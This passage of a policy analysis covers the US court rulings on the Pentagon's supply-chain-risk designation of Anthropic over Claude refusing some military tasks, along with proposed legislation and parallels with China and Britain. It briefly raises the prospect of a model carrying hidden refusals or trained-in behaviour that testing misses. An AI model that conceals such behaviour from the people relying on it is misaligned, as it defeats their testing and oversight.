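The D.C. Circuit gave that uncertainty much more weight. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, used dictionary definitions to interpret the 2018 law. To "manipulate" a product is to arrange, operate or control it skilfully, and to "deny" a function is to decline to allow it. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude in a way that denies the customer a function, because it trains the model to turn down some tasks. The majority was willing to assume that Anthropic did this "with noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in Bot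 Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

Anthropic has no remote off switch, but the majority answered that the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude, that Anthropic shapes each one in training, and that the military can't rely on systems "trapped in amber". It also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without first examining every contractor's use of the model. The majority saw no harm in the delayed notice, because Anthropic had been able to object after the exclusion and Hegseth had rejected its objections on 3 June.

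The D.C. Circuit majority disagreed with Judge Lin about motive but did not dispute her reading of the narrower statute. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its public views on AI. Yet both designations relied on Michael's memorandum.

Each court may be partly right. Hegseth tied the designation to the contract term on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view. But the contract term can't explain why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to stop using Claude, or why a contractor had to stop using it for civilian work. The exclusion from Pentagon contracts seems to have been a response to the refusal, but the wider ban looks like punishment for arguing in public.

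Together, the rulings let the Pentagon bar Claude from its own contracts but not from its contractors' other business. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It warned that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the record of Congress's deliberations points to different threats from those the majority identified using dictionary definitions. The full court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse counted three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed panels that sided with the executive.

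### The enforcement dilemma

Under the majority's reasoning, the Pentagon may treat a company as a security risk if it can enforce its limits, by training the model to refuse or by blocking requests, because it can then deny the customer a function. But a limit the company can't enforce may achieve little. Judge Karen Henderson objected to the majority's reasoning in her dissent and expected whoever replaced Anthropic to face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

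The Pentagon does not have to designate every such company. OpenAI says it controls safety software that can block requests from the Pentagon. Under the majority's definition, that should make it a bigger risk than Anthropic, which could not see or stop anything after delivery, but the Pentagon still signed with OpenAI. Suppliers therefore seem to be penalized for limits the Pentagon dislikes, not for having effective controls. This offers them only modest reassurance, since the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's two restrictions for two years before deciding they were unacceptable.

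A supplier may also be safer if its limits are written into the licence but not built into the software. The majority relied partly on occasions when Claude itself had refused tasks for government users. If a licence forbids a use but the software still allows it, it is harder to say that the supplier has manipulated anything. CCIA, however, fears that the ruling treats openly stated licence terms as a threat. Even if CCIA is wrong, the limits that would escape the ruling are those a military can most easily ignore.

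Judge Henderson used deception as the test. She read "manipulate" in light of the other items on the list, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use "deceptive means". An honest refusal would then fall outside the law. The wording doesn't settle the matter, because "extract data" need not involve bad intent and Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item. But her distinction makes practical sense, because an officer can test for an announced refusal and keep another tool ready, while a hidden one may appear in the middle of a battle.

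The majority's concern about future models is harder to dismiss. Testers can't try every request, and a company with strong views could train a later version in ways that testing would miss. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box".

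However, every advanced model is a black box in this sense, including those whose developers accepted the clause. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than the others, so its only remaining argument was its distrust of Anthropic, and a company's public refusal is poor evidence that it plans to cheat in secret.

Trade associations that represent government contractors said in a brief, which Judge Lin quoted, that their members feared similar treatment without any prior "findings or process". Industry groups also supported Anthropic on appeal, in TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026). Contractors can plan for a rule that forbids certain terms much more easily than for the chance that a term the Pentagon accepted last year will lead it to treat them as a security risk this year.

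Any supplier whose limits the Pentagon comes to dislike therefore faces this dilemma. The dilemma also creates a bad incentive, because a company that wants to keep some limits in its contract now has a reason to show that it can't enforce them.

### What the retaliation cost

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. The company estimated that the government's full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the contract's yearly value, and most of it would come from other customers.

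Anthropic made that estimate for a lawsuit, and it was not tested in practice. More than 100 business customers contacted the company in alarm, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. But Judge Lin suspended the measures within a month. The government later cited reports that Anthropic's revenue was growing, but Lin gave them little weight because they described a period when her order protected the company. The D.C. Circuit, which refused in April to suspend the other designation, referred to a "relatively contained risk of financial harm".

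A lawful exclusion of Anthropic may still produce part of the customer boycott that Judge Lin forbade in the California judgment. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor may find it cheaper to drop Claude than to prove that nobody used it on a Pentagon project.

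The threat of a boycott can deter other AI companies even if a boycott is unlikely. Suppose a company expects a Pentagon contract to bring in $100 million a year, and thinks that insisting on a limit carries a one-in-ten chance of a boycott that would cost it $2 billion. The expected loss is $200 million, twice the yearly value of the contract. The company would do better to accept the clause or to stay out of military work from the start.

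It is hard to show that this fear changed anyone's terms. Hegseth's January memorandum already required the clause, so competitors might have accepted it even if Anthropic had not been punished. OpenAI added language on surveillance three days after the President's order, so companies could evidently still ask for some terms of their own if they accepted the principle of all lawful uses.

Anthropic also had some protection because the government wanted its next model. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and White House officials discussed working with the company on it. According to news reports, NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk the month before.

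Employees at competing companies took Anthropic's side. Thirty-eight people who work on AI at major companies told Judge Lin that the measures would "chill" professional debate about the technology's dangers. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in the appeals court in their personal capacities. Their willingness to sign suggests that the measures did not fully chill debate. But no AI company is known to have changed its Pentagon contract because of the briefs, and the resignations at Google DeepMind did not stop Google's agreement.

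### Writing the limits into law

A government could also adopt the supplier's limit as its own rule. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic’s Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* calls the companies' restrictions "reverse regulation", because private firms are regulating the state, and argues that such limits belong in legislation.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill, announced in March, would put limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance into law. An "all lawful uses" clause would then no longer permit the uses Congress had forbidden, so the same contract language that removed Anthropic's limits would apply the new ones to every supplier. Companies would not have to refuse these uses themselves, and none could win business by allowing them. The law would also cover open-weight models and software that the Pentagon writes itself.

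Congress has taken some smaller steps. A 2023 defence law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. A 2024 law requires yearly reports on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. The same law states that AI should not weaken the principle that people must carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The first two provisions require disclosure but don't limit the weapons, and the third is a statement of policy on a use that hardly anyone defends.

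Another possible reform would protect suppliers without restricting the military's choice of weapons. Congress could replace "any person" in the 2018 law with "an adversary", as in the older statute, or exempt restrictions that a supplier has disclosed in advance. The Pentagon could still refuse to buy from a company like Anthropic, but could no longer call the company's openly stated terms a security risk.

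### China and Britain

No Chinese AI company is known to have openly refused a request from the Chinese army, so it is unclear exactly how Beijing would respond. It could use the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organisations to assist intelligence work, or a 2010 law on defence mobilisation, which lets the state requisition civilian resources. A company that refused would be unlikely to win a case like Anthropic's. The army may also have no need to confront the company, since it can obtain products such as Unitree's robots through universities and other buyers.

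In February 2025 China put PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, on its "unreliable entity list" after accusing it of boycotting cotton from Xinjiang. As in Anthropic's case, a government responded to a company's decision about whom to deal with, and on what terms, by officially declaring the company untrustworthy. The comparison is loose, because PVH was a buyer rather than a supplier and the dispute had nothing to do with weapons.

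Britain used legal compulsion in its dispute with Apple over encrypted iCloud data. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can order a company to maintain the ability to provide access to data. A judicial commissioner must approve the order, and the company may not reveal that it exists. The British government is not known to have barred Apple from public contracts or told other businesses to avoid the company.

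Britain's order was more coercive than anything the US government actually imposed on Anthropic, but it covered only the access that Britain wanted. The American measures never forced Anthropic to supply anything, but they affected agencies and companies that had no part in the dispute. Because these measures were public, customers, employees and judges could object within days. Britain's order was secret, and its critics learned of it only from press reports.
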